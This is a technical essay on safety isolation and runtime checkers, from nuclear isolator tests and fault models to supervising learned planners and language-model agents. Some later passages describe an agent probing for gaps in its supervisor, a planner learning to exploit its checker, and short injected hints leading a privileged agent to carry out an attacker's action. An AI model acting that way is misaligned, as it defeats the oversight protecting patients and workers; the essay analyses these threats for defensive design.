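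The maker, Foxboro, had tested the isolator at 600 volts, which is 12 times the company's figure and 5 times the voltage in the cabinets. Neither grounding both outputs nor putting 600 volts between them significantly disturbed the safety side. But with 600 volts between ground and both outputs, one channel picked up noise equal to 8% of its full scale. On a channel that measured pressure from 0 to 100 bar, that would be noise of 8 bar, which might cause a false alarm or hide a real change.

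Gucwa argued that the noise would not reach the safety circuit, because the testers had measured it at the output of a converter that was itself an isolation device. He also acknowledged that the tests had no explicit pass mark for faults applied to the outputs. The company judged the results good enough after seeing them.

Gucwa used results at 600 volts to argue that the isolator would be safe at 50. The margin seems generous even if the company was wrong about the cabinets, but the argument is reasonable only if a lower voltage can never do more harm than a higher one.

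### Generic Issue 142

By 1987 NRC staff had reason to doubt this. In a programme published in 1986, EG&G Idaho had tested isolators for the NRC with 120-volt alternating current from a source that could supply 20 amperes, and with direct current at the voltage of each isolator's power supply. According to Brookhaven's summary, isolators could suffer severe damage and pass some energy to the safety side.

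In later tests for the new safety displays, some isolators performed acceptably at the maximum credible fault but let significant voltage or current through at lower levels. The NRC opened Generic Issue 142, on leakage through electrical isolators, in June 1987.

Leaked energy could damage the safety circuit, and electrical noise could make an isolator give a false output. In one recorded case, a fault on a power line caused a false signal that the breaker connecting the generator to the grid had opened, and the reactor shut down. The shutdown left the reactor in a safe state, but a false signal could also prevent a safety system from starting when needed.

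The NRC had very little data for judging how much the problem mattered. Nobody knew how many susceptible isolators were in use, how much leaked energy would disable a safety component, or how many such components were critical. The staff recalculated existing risk studies of two plants, Oconee-3 and Grand Gulf-1, assuming their parts were less reliable. In two of the three cases, they also raised the rate of operator errors, because leaked energy could corrupt sensor readings and mislead the operators.

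| Case | Assumed effect of leaky isolators | Core melts a fix would prevent, per reactor-year: pressurised-water | Boiling-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | control and actuation failures × 1.4 | 5.37 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Best estimate | those failures and operator errors × 2 | 2.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.98 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Upper bound | those failures and operator errors × 10 | 4.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.17 × 10⁻⁴ |

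The best estimate for pressurised-water reactors is that better isolators would prevent one core melt in about 39,000 reactor-years. The staff assumed 90 such reactors with an average of 28.8 years left to run, which implies roughly a 7% chance of preventing a core melt at one of them.

The three significant digits are misleading because the factor of two came from engineering judgement and earlier analyses, not from measurements of isolators. The upper bound for these reactors is 81 times the lower bound.

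The staff also estimated that inspecting every isolator, replacing those that failed and repeating the tests each year would cost about $0.6 million per plant. On the best estimate, this would spare the public a radiation dose of 1,580 person-rem per plant, summed over everyone exposed, at about $380 per person-rem. The work would expose maintenance staff at a pressurised-water reactor to about 104 person-rem over the plant's remaining life.

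These numbers indicated a high priority, but the NRC assigned a medium one because the calculation assumed that leakage would affect all the relevant equipment at once and that the original studies had left out isolator failures entirely.

### Closed with no new requirements

Later studies were more reassuring. In *Risk assessment of isolation devices in safety systems*, Mitchell reported many isolator problems that needed adjustment or maintenance, but found no incident with a safety implication. Even several simultaneous isolator failures added little to the calculated risk of core damage, although Mitchell said the analyses were not extensive.

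The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the resolution of Generic Issue 142* (1993) likewise found no record of a fault at an isolator damaging a safety system. It rated the risk as low, based on the expected frequency of such faults. The agency imposed no new requirements. The memorandum resolving the issue is dated 9 March 1993, according to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*.

The operating record gives this decision some support. Plants had reported more than 700 isolator failures since 1984, with no damage to a safety system. That is encouraging, but the staff found that isolators had not been exposed to the kinds of failure that cause leakage. The record therefore suggests that dangerous faults seldom reached the isolators, and is weaker evidence of what would have happened if one had.

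NRC staff cautioned that the good record came partly from plants that used mainly electromechanical controls, and might not apply to digital or electronic ones. Moving a relay takes a fair amount of energy, but far less can damage a transistor or change a stored bit. The NRC's research office therefore recommended new review guidance for future digital plants, and for existing plants that replaced analogue safety systems with digital ones.

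### Brookhaven's step-by-step tests

Fourteen months after the NRC closed the issue, Brookhaven published the experiment that tested the original worry directly. Its engineers tested twelve isolator models of the kinds found in nuclear plants, nine that used transformers and three that used light. The engineers applied short pulses to the output terminals, raising the voltage in steps of 10% from 10% to 110% of the maximum, or from 12 volts to 132.

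Each pulse lasted half a cycle of ordinary 60-hertz current, about 8 milliseconds, but rose almost instantly to its peak. This made it much harsher than an ordinary wave of the same voltage, because the two sides of an isolation barrier act as a capacitor. A capacitor passes a current I = C × dV/dt, where C is the capacitance and dV/dt is how fast the voltage changes. If C is 10 picofarads, an ordinary 120-volt supply, which peaks at 170 volts and changes by at most 64,000 volts per second, drives less than a millionth of an ampere through the barrier. Brookhaven's pulse reached the same peak in about 50 billionths of a second, which drives about 34 thousandths of an ampere, more than 50,000 times as much.

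The engineers connected a 1,000-ohm resistor on the safety side and measured the voltage V across it. The energy that got through is the integral of V²/1,000 over the length of the pulse.

All twelve isolators kept their barriers intact, but only three leaked most at 100% of the maximum credible voltage. Seven leaked most at a lower voltage, and two at 110%. One isolator leaked most at 72 volts and another at 12 volts, the lowest level in the test. EG&G Idaho's programme had already found energy passing through two of the twelve models, and both leaked most below the maximum credible voltage.

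Eleven of the twelve models never leaked more than 0.54 microjoules. The twelfth let through 349 microjoules at 90% of full voltage, though the engineers could not reproduce this on a retest. Brookhaven called all the leaks insignificant. That is fair for the eleven, but by its own test plan, somewhat more than 100 microjoules is enough to damage a medium- or high-power transistor. Still, the pulse was harsher than anything likely in a plant, and sensitive parts are usually some distance from the isolator's terminals. The nuclear version of the twelfth isolator also has a fuse and protective diodes, which the tested one lacked.

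Ten of the twelve isolators stopped transmitting signals during the tests, most after the first 12-volt pulse. The safety side was unharmed, so this does not count as a failure of isolation, but it would leave the operators without those readings. Three of the five multichannel models lost every channel after a fault on one. Brookhaven attributed this common-cause failure inside the isolator to a shared power supply on the output side.

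Reusing the same unit for every voltage weakens the experiment's main result. The engineers did not repair damage or replace blown fuses between pulses, so the full-voltage pulse often hit an isolator that had stopped working many steps earlier. If the leak was largest at 72 volts, the cause may have been that model's vulnerability to that voltage or damage from the five earlier pulses. Testing a new unit at each voltage would have separated the two explanations.

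Brookhaven did not think that isolators already in plants needed retesting. It recommended testing new ones at several fault levels up to the maximum credible fault, because a test at the maximum alone could miss the worst case.

### Why the largest fault may not be the worst

Testing only at the maximum credible fault assumes that a device that withstands the largest fault will withstand all smaller ones. The rules do not state this assumption. It holds for some kinds of damage, such as overheating in a resistor, where the heat rises with the square of the voltage.

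The maximum credible fault may not be the worst case for a device with protective parts, because these often act only above some threshold. In an example from Brookhaven's test plan, the energy getting through an isolator rises to 90 microjoules at 80 volts and falls below 40 by 140 volts. About 100 microjoules would damage a power transistor. The leak seems well short of that at the maximum credible voltage of 120, but it nearly reaches it at 80 volts. The test plan calls a range like the one around 80 volts a "blind spot".

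Electrical faults also differ in more than voltage. In the capacitor example, the speed of the voltage rise changed the result by a factor of more than 50,000. Brookhaven did not have the resources to test longer faults, other frequencies, higher voltages, or leakage between the channels of one isolator. It also suspected that isolators leak differently as they age. Testing each of these variables would multiply the number of tests, and the result would still depend on whether real faults resemble the tested ones. Engineers call the probability that they do "assumption coverage".

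The NRC's 2016 guidance calls for owners to analyse the whole range of possible faults, then confirm the analysis with tests "at the extremes of fault conditions". This still leaves intermediate fault levels largely to analysis. That is defensible if the analysis is good enough to predict any intermediate level at which an isolation device would leak, but nobody seems to have predicted the leakage that led to Generic Issue 142.

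### From voltages to data

Optical fibre solves much of the electrical problem, because glass does not carry current. It can still deliver a message that crashes the computer at the other end. The NRC's guidance gives plants credit for the electrical isolation, but leaves communication between safety and non-safety systems to other documents.

The most thorough remedy is a one-way link, often called a data diode. The safety side of the link has only a light source and the display side has only a light detector, so no software error or intruder on the display side can send anything back. But the display also cannot acknowledge messages or request lost ones again. The sender therefore has to repeat its readings constantly, and the receiver has to detect gaps, for instance by checking a counter in each message.

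A one-way link would suit the warehouse vehicle's braking checker when it sends its status to the telemetry program, but not the hospital's supervisor, which must receive requests from the agent.

Some nuclear safety computers also have to receive data, and the NRC issued interim guidance on this in 2007 and revised it in 2009. Under this guidance, a safety computer should be able to do its job without any information from outside its safety division. A separate communications processor should deal with the network and place incoming data in shared memory, so that the safety computer never has to stop for a message or wait for a reply. Designers should fix the length and format of every message in advance. If an ordinary workstation can send commands to safety equipment, the safety system's commands must take priority.

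The same guidance lists about a dozen ways communication can go wrong. For example, messages may arrive corrupted, late, twice or in the wrong order, or be too long for the memory reserved for them. Unlike voltages, these faults can't be ranked on a single scale, so none of them is the maximum, and each needs its own defence and test.

### Two network failures

In January 2003 the Slammer worm got into the network of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the company's firewall. It infected a server that lacked an available security update, and its traffic overloaded the network. The plant lost its safety parameter display for nearly five hours and another monitoring computer for about six. The reactor had been shut down since the previous year, and the worm did not affect the protection system or the older analogue instruments.

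The industry had installed so many isolators because of this same kind of display. Isolators protect the safety system from the display, but they don't protect the display from the office network. If the reactor had been running, the operators would have been without one of their main sources of information, and the NRC's risk estimates for Generic Issue 142 had counted operator error as a danger.

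In August 2006, heavy traffic on the control network at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama caused the controllers of two pumps that circulate water through the Unit 3 reactor to stop responding. Both pumps stopped, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. A controller in the water-treatment system failed at about the same time, but the owner could not establish whether it had caused the traffic or failed because of it. None of the equipment involved was safety equipment, so an isolation device between the safety and non-safety systems would have made no difference. The owner installed firewalls to limit the traffic that could reach the pump controllers.

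Both failures involved too much traffic, which does have a maximum. A common type of network link running at 100 million bits per second can carry at most about 149,000 of the smallest packets each second. A tester can send that many and see whether the controller keeps working. The largest fault still may not be the worst. A firewall that blocks any sender above 10,000 packets a second will stop the full flood but let through 9,000 packets a second, which may be enough to stall an old controller.

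### What would a maximum credible message be?

Errors in the contents of messages are harder to rank by severity. Suppose the warehouse vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second and its braking checker receives the speed over a data link. The checker can reject a reading of 900 metres per second as impossible. A reading of 1 metre per second is a much smaller error but far more dangerous, because it looks normal and the checker would calculate a stopping distance of 0.35 metres when the vehicle needs 1.2.

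With a language model on the other side, even the size of an error is no longer meaningful, because the severity of a message depends on what the receiver does with it and on the state of everything else at the time. The hospital's agent might send its supervisor a request to delete every medication record, which is drastic, but a simple rule will block it. A request to keep backups for one day instead of thirty looks like routine maintenance, and the rules may allow it. It does no harm until a disk fails and the staff discover that the damage is older than the only backup.

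An engineer can estimate a maximum credible voltage because something physical limits it. A 120-volt supply will not normally put 600 volts on a wire. Similar voltages also tend to have similar effects, so Brookhaven could reasonably use eleven levels to represent the whole range.

Neither of these holds for a model's text. A message of 100 printable characters can take about 10¹⁹⁸ forms, and changing one character may turn a request to restart a test server into a request to restart the one that holds the medication records. Limiting a message's length does not reliably limit the harm it can cause. The Twin Agent design limited hints to 100 characters, but some still led the privileged agent to carry out an attacker's action.

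Testers should send a supervisor thousands of hostile messages. But even if it withstands them all, they cannot conclude much about untested messages, because there is no clear sense in which one piece of text lies between two others. Unlike a stray voltage, a message may also come from an agent that chose it to get past the supervisor. Nuclear regulators take a different approach to software faults that several safety channels might share. They assume that the common-cause failure happens and ask whether the plant would cope.

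Designers can avoid part of the problem by restricting what may cross the boundary, as type-directed privilege separation does. In the e-mail task, the receiver accepts only messages that identify one of twelve engineers as available or unavailable. A developer can test all 24 possible messages, and nobody has to judge which messages are credible.

Testing 24 messages is easy only if they can be tested one at a time. If the receiver's response depends on earlier messages, the order matters, and there are about 63 trillion possible sequences of ten messages. A receiver that handles each message independently avoids this problem, but a supervisor may need to keep a record of past requests to detect when a series of permitted commands adds up to a forbidden one.

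## Checkers: when the data crossing the boundary is valid but wrong

A receiver that accepts only 24 possible messages about twelve engineers will still accept a false one. If the quarantined agent reports that engineer 7 is available when she is on leave, the message has the right format and arrives on time, so every mechanism at the boundary lets it through.

The warehouse vehicle can fail in the same way, with worse results. Suppose a worker in grey overalls kneels beside a grey pallet, and the planner's neural network classifies the two as one object at the side of the aisle. The planner sends the command "straight ahead, 2 metres per second". It has stayed inside its own memory and time slot and used the right port, and the speed is within the permitted range. The vehicle drives at the worker even though it has complete freedom from interference.

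Conventional programs also produce wrong answers, but many of their faults show up as something a partition can catch, such as a write to a forbidden address or a loop that never ends. A vision network performs much the same multiplications for every image, so it takes about the same time and produces the same kind of output whether or not it has correctly identified what the image shows. Its typical fault is therefore a well-formed but wrong answer. Detecting this requires a component with its own information about the world outside the computer.

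### A hazard from a function with no integrity level

Engineers can overlook this kind of fault when they decide which components need special care. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) gives an example from driver assistance. A car offers hands-off driving only on motorways, and a perception network detects whether the car is on one. If the network misclassifies a similar road nearby as the motorway, the car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car may steer out of its lane into another vehicle.

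Under ISO 26262, engineers grade a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can cope. Abbaspour and colleagues chose grade 2 on each scale. The standard's table rates that combination QM, so the function needs no integrity level. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. It requires a further assessment of the remaining risk if the hazard could injure someone and the driver might not be able to prevent it. The network's mistake meets both conditions, so it needs this assessment even though ISO 26262 assigns no integrity level.

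This is a hazard analysis, not an accident report, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high. The QM rating may also be too low, because it relies on a driver who is ready to take over. If drivers with their hands off the wheel are one grade worse at taking over, the table gives level A. But a higher level would not have corrected the network's mistake, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions and here nothing malfunctions.

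Abbaspour and colleagues propose that the car confirm its location with at least three kinds of sensor, and that it alert the driver and slow down if a confidence score falls below 0.80. The extra sensors help because they provide independent evidence. The score is a weaker safeguard because it comes from the module being checked, and a network can give a wrong output a high confidence score.

They also want at least 99% of the module's classifications to be correct, with no more than one error in ten hours. If the module classifies the road five times a second, the rate they set for the confidence score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. A network that only just reached 99% would get 1,800 of them wrong.

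### How a checker takes over

The best-known design for a checker is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. They wanted engineers to be able to replace control software in a running system without staking the system on the new version. On the warehouse vehicle it would work like this:

1. The complex controller, here the planner, does the normal work. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
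2. A much simpler fallback controller can keep the vehicle safe but can't do its job. It applies the brakes.
3. In every cycle, the checker calculates whether the fallback could still prevent a collision if the planner did its worst until the next cycle.
4. If it could, a switch passes on the planner's command. If not, the switch hands control to the fallback.

Designers have to work out in advance the set of states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. The checker must switch to the fallback before the vehicle leaves that set, because switching after the danger appears will be too late. The checker only has to test whether the planner's command keeps the vehicle within the set, not whether the command is sensible. This calculation is far easier than planning a route, so engineers can hope to verify the checker thoroughly.

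ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard for this kind of design, which it calls run-time assurance. It was published in 2017 for drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The complex function can stay at a lower level of assurance, but the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions need as much assurance as the hazard requires. The standard also includes an input manager, which checks the data the monitor relies on. A design may have several recovery functions. For example, a drone might first try to climb away from the ground and open a parachute only if that fails.

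### The stopping-distance test

The vehicle's stopping distance of 1.2 metres at 2 metres per second assumes that the planner keeps the speed constant during the 0.1-second reaction time. Under the Simplex rule, the checker has to allow for the planner's worst possible command, which is full acceleration.

If the vehicle can accelerate as hard as it brakes, at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 0.21 metres during the reaction time and reaches 2.2 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes 2.2²/(2 × 2) = 1.21 metres. The checker should therefore brake when the nearest obstacle is closer than 1.42 metres.

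Suppose the kneeling worker is 1.8 metres ahead and the planner keeps the vehicle moving at 2 metres per second. The checker reads the laser sensor every 50 milliseconds, and the vehicle covers 0.1 metres between readings, so the readings are 1.8, 1.7, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4 metres. The fifth is below the 1.42-metre threshold, so the checker applies the brakes. The vehicle travels 0.1 metres before the brakes take hold and 1 metre while braking, so it stops 0.3 metres from the worker.

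The switching rule must also specify when the planner gets control back. By the time the vehicle has slowed to 1 metre per second, the worker is 0.55 metres away and the test requires only 0.47 metres. If the checker released the brakes then, it would return control to a planner that still has not detected the worker. It is better to keep the brakes on until the vehicle has stopped and the way ahead has been clear for a few seconds.

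The test depends on the numbers its designers chose. If spilled water halves the deceleration, the vehicle needs up to 2.63 metres to stop. The brakes come on at 1.42 metres, so it could hit the worker at about 1.6 metres per second. If the floor is dry but the worker is walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second, the safe distance grows to 3.22 metres. Allowing for both takes 6.1 metres, and a vehicle that needs that much clear floor will keep stopping for shelves at the ends of aisles.

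### When the probabilities multiply

Multiplying the failure rates of the planner and the checker can underestimate how often both fail together. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that their failures are not independent, because some situations are hard for every program. Suppose 1% of dangerous situations are hard, and each component fails independently in a tenth of the hard ones and never in the others. Each component then fails in one dangerous situation in a thousand. Multiplying those rates predicts that both will fail together in one situation in a million, but they do so in one in ten thousand, a hundred times more often.

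Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, identified a case where multiplication is justified. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim plausibly that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that such a claim might be believable. Littlewood and Rushby call this second kind of system "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail because of a design fault.

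Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand (an occasion when the system has to act), and let pB be the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
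3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
4. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about it, the same for every demand. Knowing that it is imperfect gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this particular demand. The two events are therefore independent, and the probability of system failure is at most pA × pB.

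Hard situations no longer spoil the multiplication, because pB describes the channel as a whole and not its performance on particular demands.

This works only if the property excludes every failure. A valid mathematical proof of the checker's software would not be enough by itself, because the specification it was proved against may be wrong. Step 4 also assumes that pA and pB are known, but a real assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. For example, if the engineers misunderstood what the system was supposed to do, both channels are probably wrong.

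Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a third number, C, the probability that the two channels share a fault. They assume that the system always fails if there is one. The bound becomes:

P(system failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

Here PA and PB are the assessor's estimates for the two channels if they share no fault. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻⁵ a reasonable value for C and 10⁻³ for each of PA and PB. Their product is then 10⁻⁶, and the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 91,000 demands.

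Nearly all of that total comes from C. Making the planner ten times more reliable would reduce the bound by only about 8%. Assessors are also reluctant to accept a much smaller C, and guidance for British nuclear plants recommends 10⁻⁵ as the limit for common-cause faults. The airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours looks unattainable with this method. Littlewood and Rushby say this could mean either that their method is inadequate for such targets or that people should be sceptical of anyone who claims to have met them.

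The bound suits a learned planner well because it needs only a failure probability for the complex channel. Engineers can estimate that by testing under realistic conditions, down to about one in ten thousand. The claim of perfection applies only to the checker. A maker who puts a vision network inside the checker can no longer make that claim, so the multiplication in the bound is no longer justified.

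### Checkers that miss some errors

Many checkers miss some errors by design. If a program calculates sines, a checker that rejects any answer above 1 is simple and needs little computation, but it will accept 0.3 when the correct answer is 0.8. The usual measure of such a checker is its coverage, the probability that it flags a failure when one occurs.

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows that coverage depends on the checker and also on which errors the complex component makes and how often. An improvement to that component can therefore make the whole system worse.

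Suppose the vehicle's laser scans a plane at ankle height. The planner makes 100 dangerous errors a year, nearly all involving people or pallets on the floor, and the checker catches 99. After the maker retrains the network, the planner makes only 20 dangerous errors a year, but five involve steel beams at chest height, which the checker misses because they are above the laser's plane. The number of errors that get past the unchanged checker has risen from one a year to five, and its coverage has fallen from 99% to 75%.

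Even if the planner stays the same, coverage is easy to miscalculate. Suppose the vehicle spends 90% of its time in the aisles, where the checker catches 99% of the planner's errors, and 10% at the loading dock, where it catches half. Weighting these rates by time gives a coverage of 94%. But if 80% of the errors happen at the dock, the true coverage is 60%.

A common way to measure coverage is to insert faults and count how many the checker catches. Popov and Strigini think this can work well for memory errors caused by radiation, because testers can expose the computer to the same mix of radiation at a higher intensity. They find little reason to trust the measured coverage for design faults, since the inserted faults may be nothing like the real ones. A retrained network's mistakes are closer to design faults in this respect, so its makers would need to measure coverage again on the new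 network's errors.

### False alarms

A checker can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to monitors that watch a working system and raise an alarm when it seems unsafe, which is closer to the warehouse vehicle than a reactor's shutdown system is. They give one bound for the rate of missed failures and another for the rate of false alarms:

missed failures ≤ M₁ + F × P₁

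false alarms ≤ M₂ + G × P₂

F is the rate at which the complex component fails. P₁ is the probability that the monitor can ever miss a failure, and P₂ is the probability that it can ever raise a false alarm. G is the rate at which a monitor that can raise false alarms does so. M₁ and M₂ cover anything the monitor and the complex component share, such as a sensor. Multiplying each rate by the harm from that kind of failure and adding the results gives a bound on the total risk.

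Suppose the planner fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours, P₁ is one in a thousand, and shared sensors add one missed failure per million hours. The checker then misses at most one failure per 500,000 hours on average. Suppose also that dust on the laser causes one false stop per 1,000 hours, P₂ is 1%, and a flawed checker would stop the vehicle needlessly once per ten hours. The vehicle then makes at most one false stop per 500 hours on average.

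A false stop is a small nuisance if the vehicle is carrying cardboard boxes. But if hard braking can throw half a tonne of tiles off the pallet, makers need a much stronger guarantee against false alarms. That guarantee is hard to provide because the checker can cause a false alarm on its own, whereas a missed failure requires both the planner and the checker to go wrong. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a P₁ of one in a thousand is often good enough, but that P₂ may have to be as low as one in a million when a false alarm is dangerous.

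In May 1997, a false alarm on American Airlines Flight 903 nearly contributed to a crash. The Airbus A300 had stalled several times, and its pilots were trying to recover. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the main flight instruments went blank during the recovery.

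The monitor had no fault in the usual sense, because it did what its designers had specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding near-perfect software for a monitor if the condition it tests is an unreliable sign of the danger. The calculation must also include how often that condition is wrong.

Designers can also go too far in suppressing false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the active one was producing correct commands but could not send them to the pumps. A backup system should have warned the crew, but the display discarded its warning unless both computers had failed, a rule probably meant to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

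Littlewood and Rushby argue that checking each piece of software against its own requirements would not have revealed this problem, because the requirements were wrong. A monitor should test something closer to the danger, such as whether the tanks that feed the engines contain enough fuel.

### What a checker needs, and what software agents lack

A checker needs trustworthy measurements, a safety condition it can calculate, and a safe fallback. The warehouse vehicle nearly meets all three requirements. Its checker relies on a laser and a wheel sensor that the planner can't alter, although thick smoke could block the laser and the planner's cameras at the same time. Its safety condition is a short formula. Its fallback is to stop, which is nearly always safe in a warehouse, unless the vehicle stops in the path of a closing fire door. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to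 be able to fly it.

For the hospital's software agent, measurement is the easiest of the three to fix. If the agent reports that last night's backup is complete, the supervisor should query the backup server directly rather than rely on a log the agent can edit.

The safe condition is much harder. A supervisor can check that the hospital always has 30 daily backups, or that no command deletes a medication record. But no list of such conditions covers every harmful command, so the supervisor remains a partial checker, and its coverage can drop whenever the agent gets a new model. A second language model can judge the remaining requests, but it does not qualify as possibly perfect.

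Refusing a request may not be a safe fallback either. Suppose the agent takes the medication database offline for an upgrade, and the supervisor then blocks the command that would bring it back because the new version is not on its approved list. The nurses have no records until somebody intervenes. The supervisor can instead save a copy of the database before the upgrade and restore it if a later step fails. In Simplex terms, it allows only actions from which the fallback can recover. This works for files and settings, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an e-mail.

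Agents also undermine the fourth step of Littlewood and Rushby's argument, in which a flaw in the simple channel gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail. That is reasonable for a planner whose failures have nothing to do with the checker. But an agent that looks for ways around its checker may attempt a harmful command because it has found a gap. Suppose it attempts a harmful command in one in a thousand tasks when the checker is sound, but in one in ten when the checker has a flaw. If the probability of a flaw is one in a thousand, the bound for each task is one in ten thousand, instead of the one in a million that independence would give.

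A vehicle's planner could develop the same habit if its makers trained it by trial and error with the checker switched on. It might learn to drive fast towards anything the checker would brake for, and then do the same with things the checker can't detect. Training the planner without the checker would avoid this.

### Standards for systems with a learned component

Several bodies are writing safety standards for systems that contain AI, and most of this work is unfinished. For industrial systems in general, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control (the checker design), and AI used to design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

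Part 1 of its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three uses and is meant to work alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN. Part 3 contains worked examples. It was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's listing, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

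In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) for carmakers. Its scope includes unsafe behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies" of AI components, which covers valid but wrong answers. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) explain how it fits with the older standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and still applies to the hardware and ordinary software that run a neural network. ISO 21448 covers the limits of a design that works as intended. ISO/PAS 8800 adds rules for training data, for testing the network, and for monitoring it once the car is on the road. Scholz and colleagues complain that carmakers have little guidance on using the three together.

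ISO is planning a series of standards to follow ISO/PAS 8800. The first part, which only defines terms, was at the proposal stage in March 2026, and ISO has since registered it as a project.

Aviation's forthcoming standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, describes a cautious first edition that covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It excludes information security, and developers may not use it for components that need more than level C, the middle of aviation's five assurance levels. After a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the two organisations were aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target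 of 31 December 2026.

Neural networks may still be usable in the most critical functions despite the level C limit. Littlewood and Rushby cite aircraft guidelines under which a level C main channel and a level A monitor can together form a level A system. A network developed under the new standard could in principle be that main channel, if engineers can find a condition for the monitor to test and a safe response when the test fails.

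The European regulator EASA (2026) consulted until August on a third version of its AI guidance, which also covers both systems that learn by trial and error and operations where no person is present. Those operations lose a common fallback, because no pilot can take over when a monitor raises an alarm.

Nuclear regulators have published principles but no AI standard. The Canadian, British and American authorities issued a joint paper on AI in September 2024, which creates no new requirements. An American plant that wants to use a neural network near its protection system must still meet the existing rule on credible failures outside the safety system. One obvious failure to consider would be the network outputting a wrong temperature with high confidence.

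## Fault models, and the ways a fault can be unforeseen

A fault model records which failures engineers consider credible. Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, calls it the fault hypothesis and considers it the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system. Without one, designers don't know which defences to build and assessors don't know what to test.

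A fault model groups the parts that a single fault can disable together. Engineers call each group a fault containment region and assume that separate regions fail independently. Kopetz treats a whole chip as one region because everything on it shares silicon, a power supply and a clock, and designers can remove only some of these dependencies. By that rule, a braking checker on a safety island and a planner elsewhere on the same chip could fail together. NASA's *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) is less strict, accepting that well-designed regions inside a device can make some failures much less likely, depending on the nature and location of the fault.

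The model also covers how each region can fail and how often. Kopetz's rough figures for a single chip are less than one permanent failure in 10 million hours, less than one temporary failure in which the chip keeps sending wrong output in 100,000 hours, and less than one temporary failure in which it sends no output in 1,000 hours.

A temporary fault can do lasting damage. If radiation changes the deceleration stored by the warehouse vehicle's braking checker, the chip may work perfectly a moment later, but the number stays wrong until something corrects it. Kopetz therefore wants the fault model to cover how the system detects a failure and how long it takes to repair corrupted data. Rushby (2001), in *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, adds the total number of faults that may occur and how quickly they may arrive, since a system still recovering from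 one fault may not survive another.

### What a failed computer might do

The number of computers a system needs depends heavily on how its designers assume a part can fail. The table gives this number for systems whose computers must keep agreeing on something, such as a sensor reading, after one or two of them fail.

| What a failed computer might do | To survive one failure | To survive two |
|---|---|---|
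| Stop sending | 2 | 3 |
| Send wrong data, but the same data to everyone | 3 | 5 |
| Anything at all | 4 | 7 |

Rushby gives a formula for how many computers are needed to keep clocks synchronised when computers fail in different ways. The total must be greater than 3a + 2s + m, where a is the number of faulty computers that may do anything, s is the number that send the same wrong data to everyone, and m is the number whose failure the others reliably detect.

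A fourth computer is needed, even though three can hold a majority vote, because a faulty computer may send conflicting messages to the others. Suppose computers A, B and C must agree on whether to brake, and a fault makes C send "brake" to A and "don't brake" to B. A can ask B what C sent. But when B replies "don't brake", A cannot tell whether C sent conflicting messages or B is faulty and misreporting. With a fourth computer, the three healthy ones can exchange what they received from C and find the same majority. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can do this with only three computers, unless the messages carry digital signatures.

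An assumption that rules out fewer kinds of failure is more likely to be true. A computer that stops cleanly also satisfies the assumption that it might do anything, so that assumption holds at least as often as the assumption that it will stop cleanly. The main benefit of designing for arbitrary failures is that nobody has to produce evidence about how the parts fail. Rushby thinks engineers often miss this and dismiss the approach as protection against exotic faults that never happen in practice, although such faults have turned up in several closely monitored systems.

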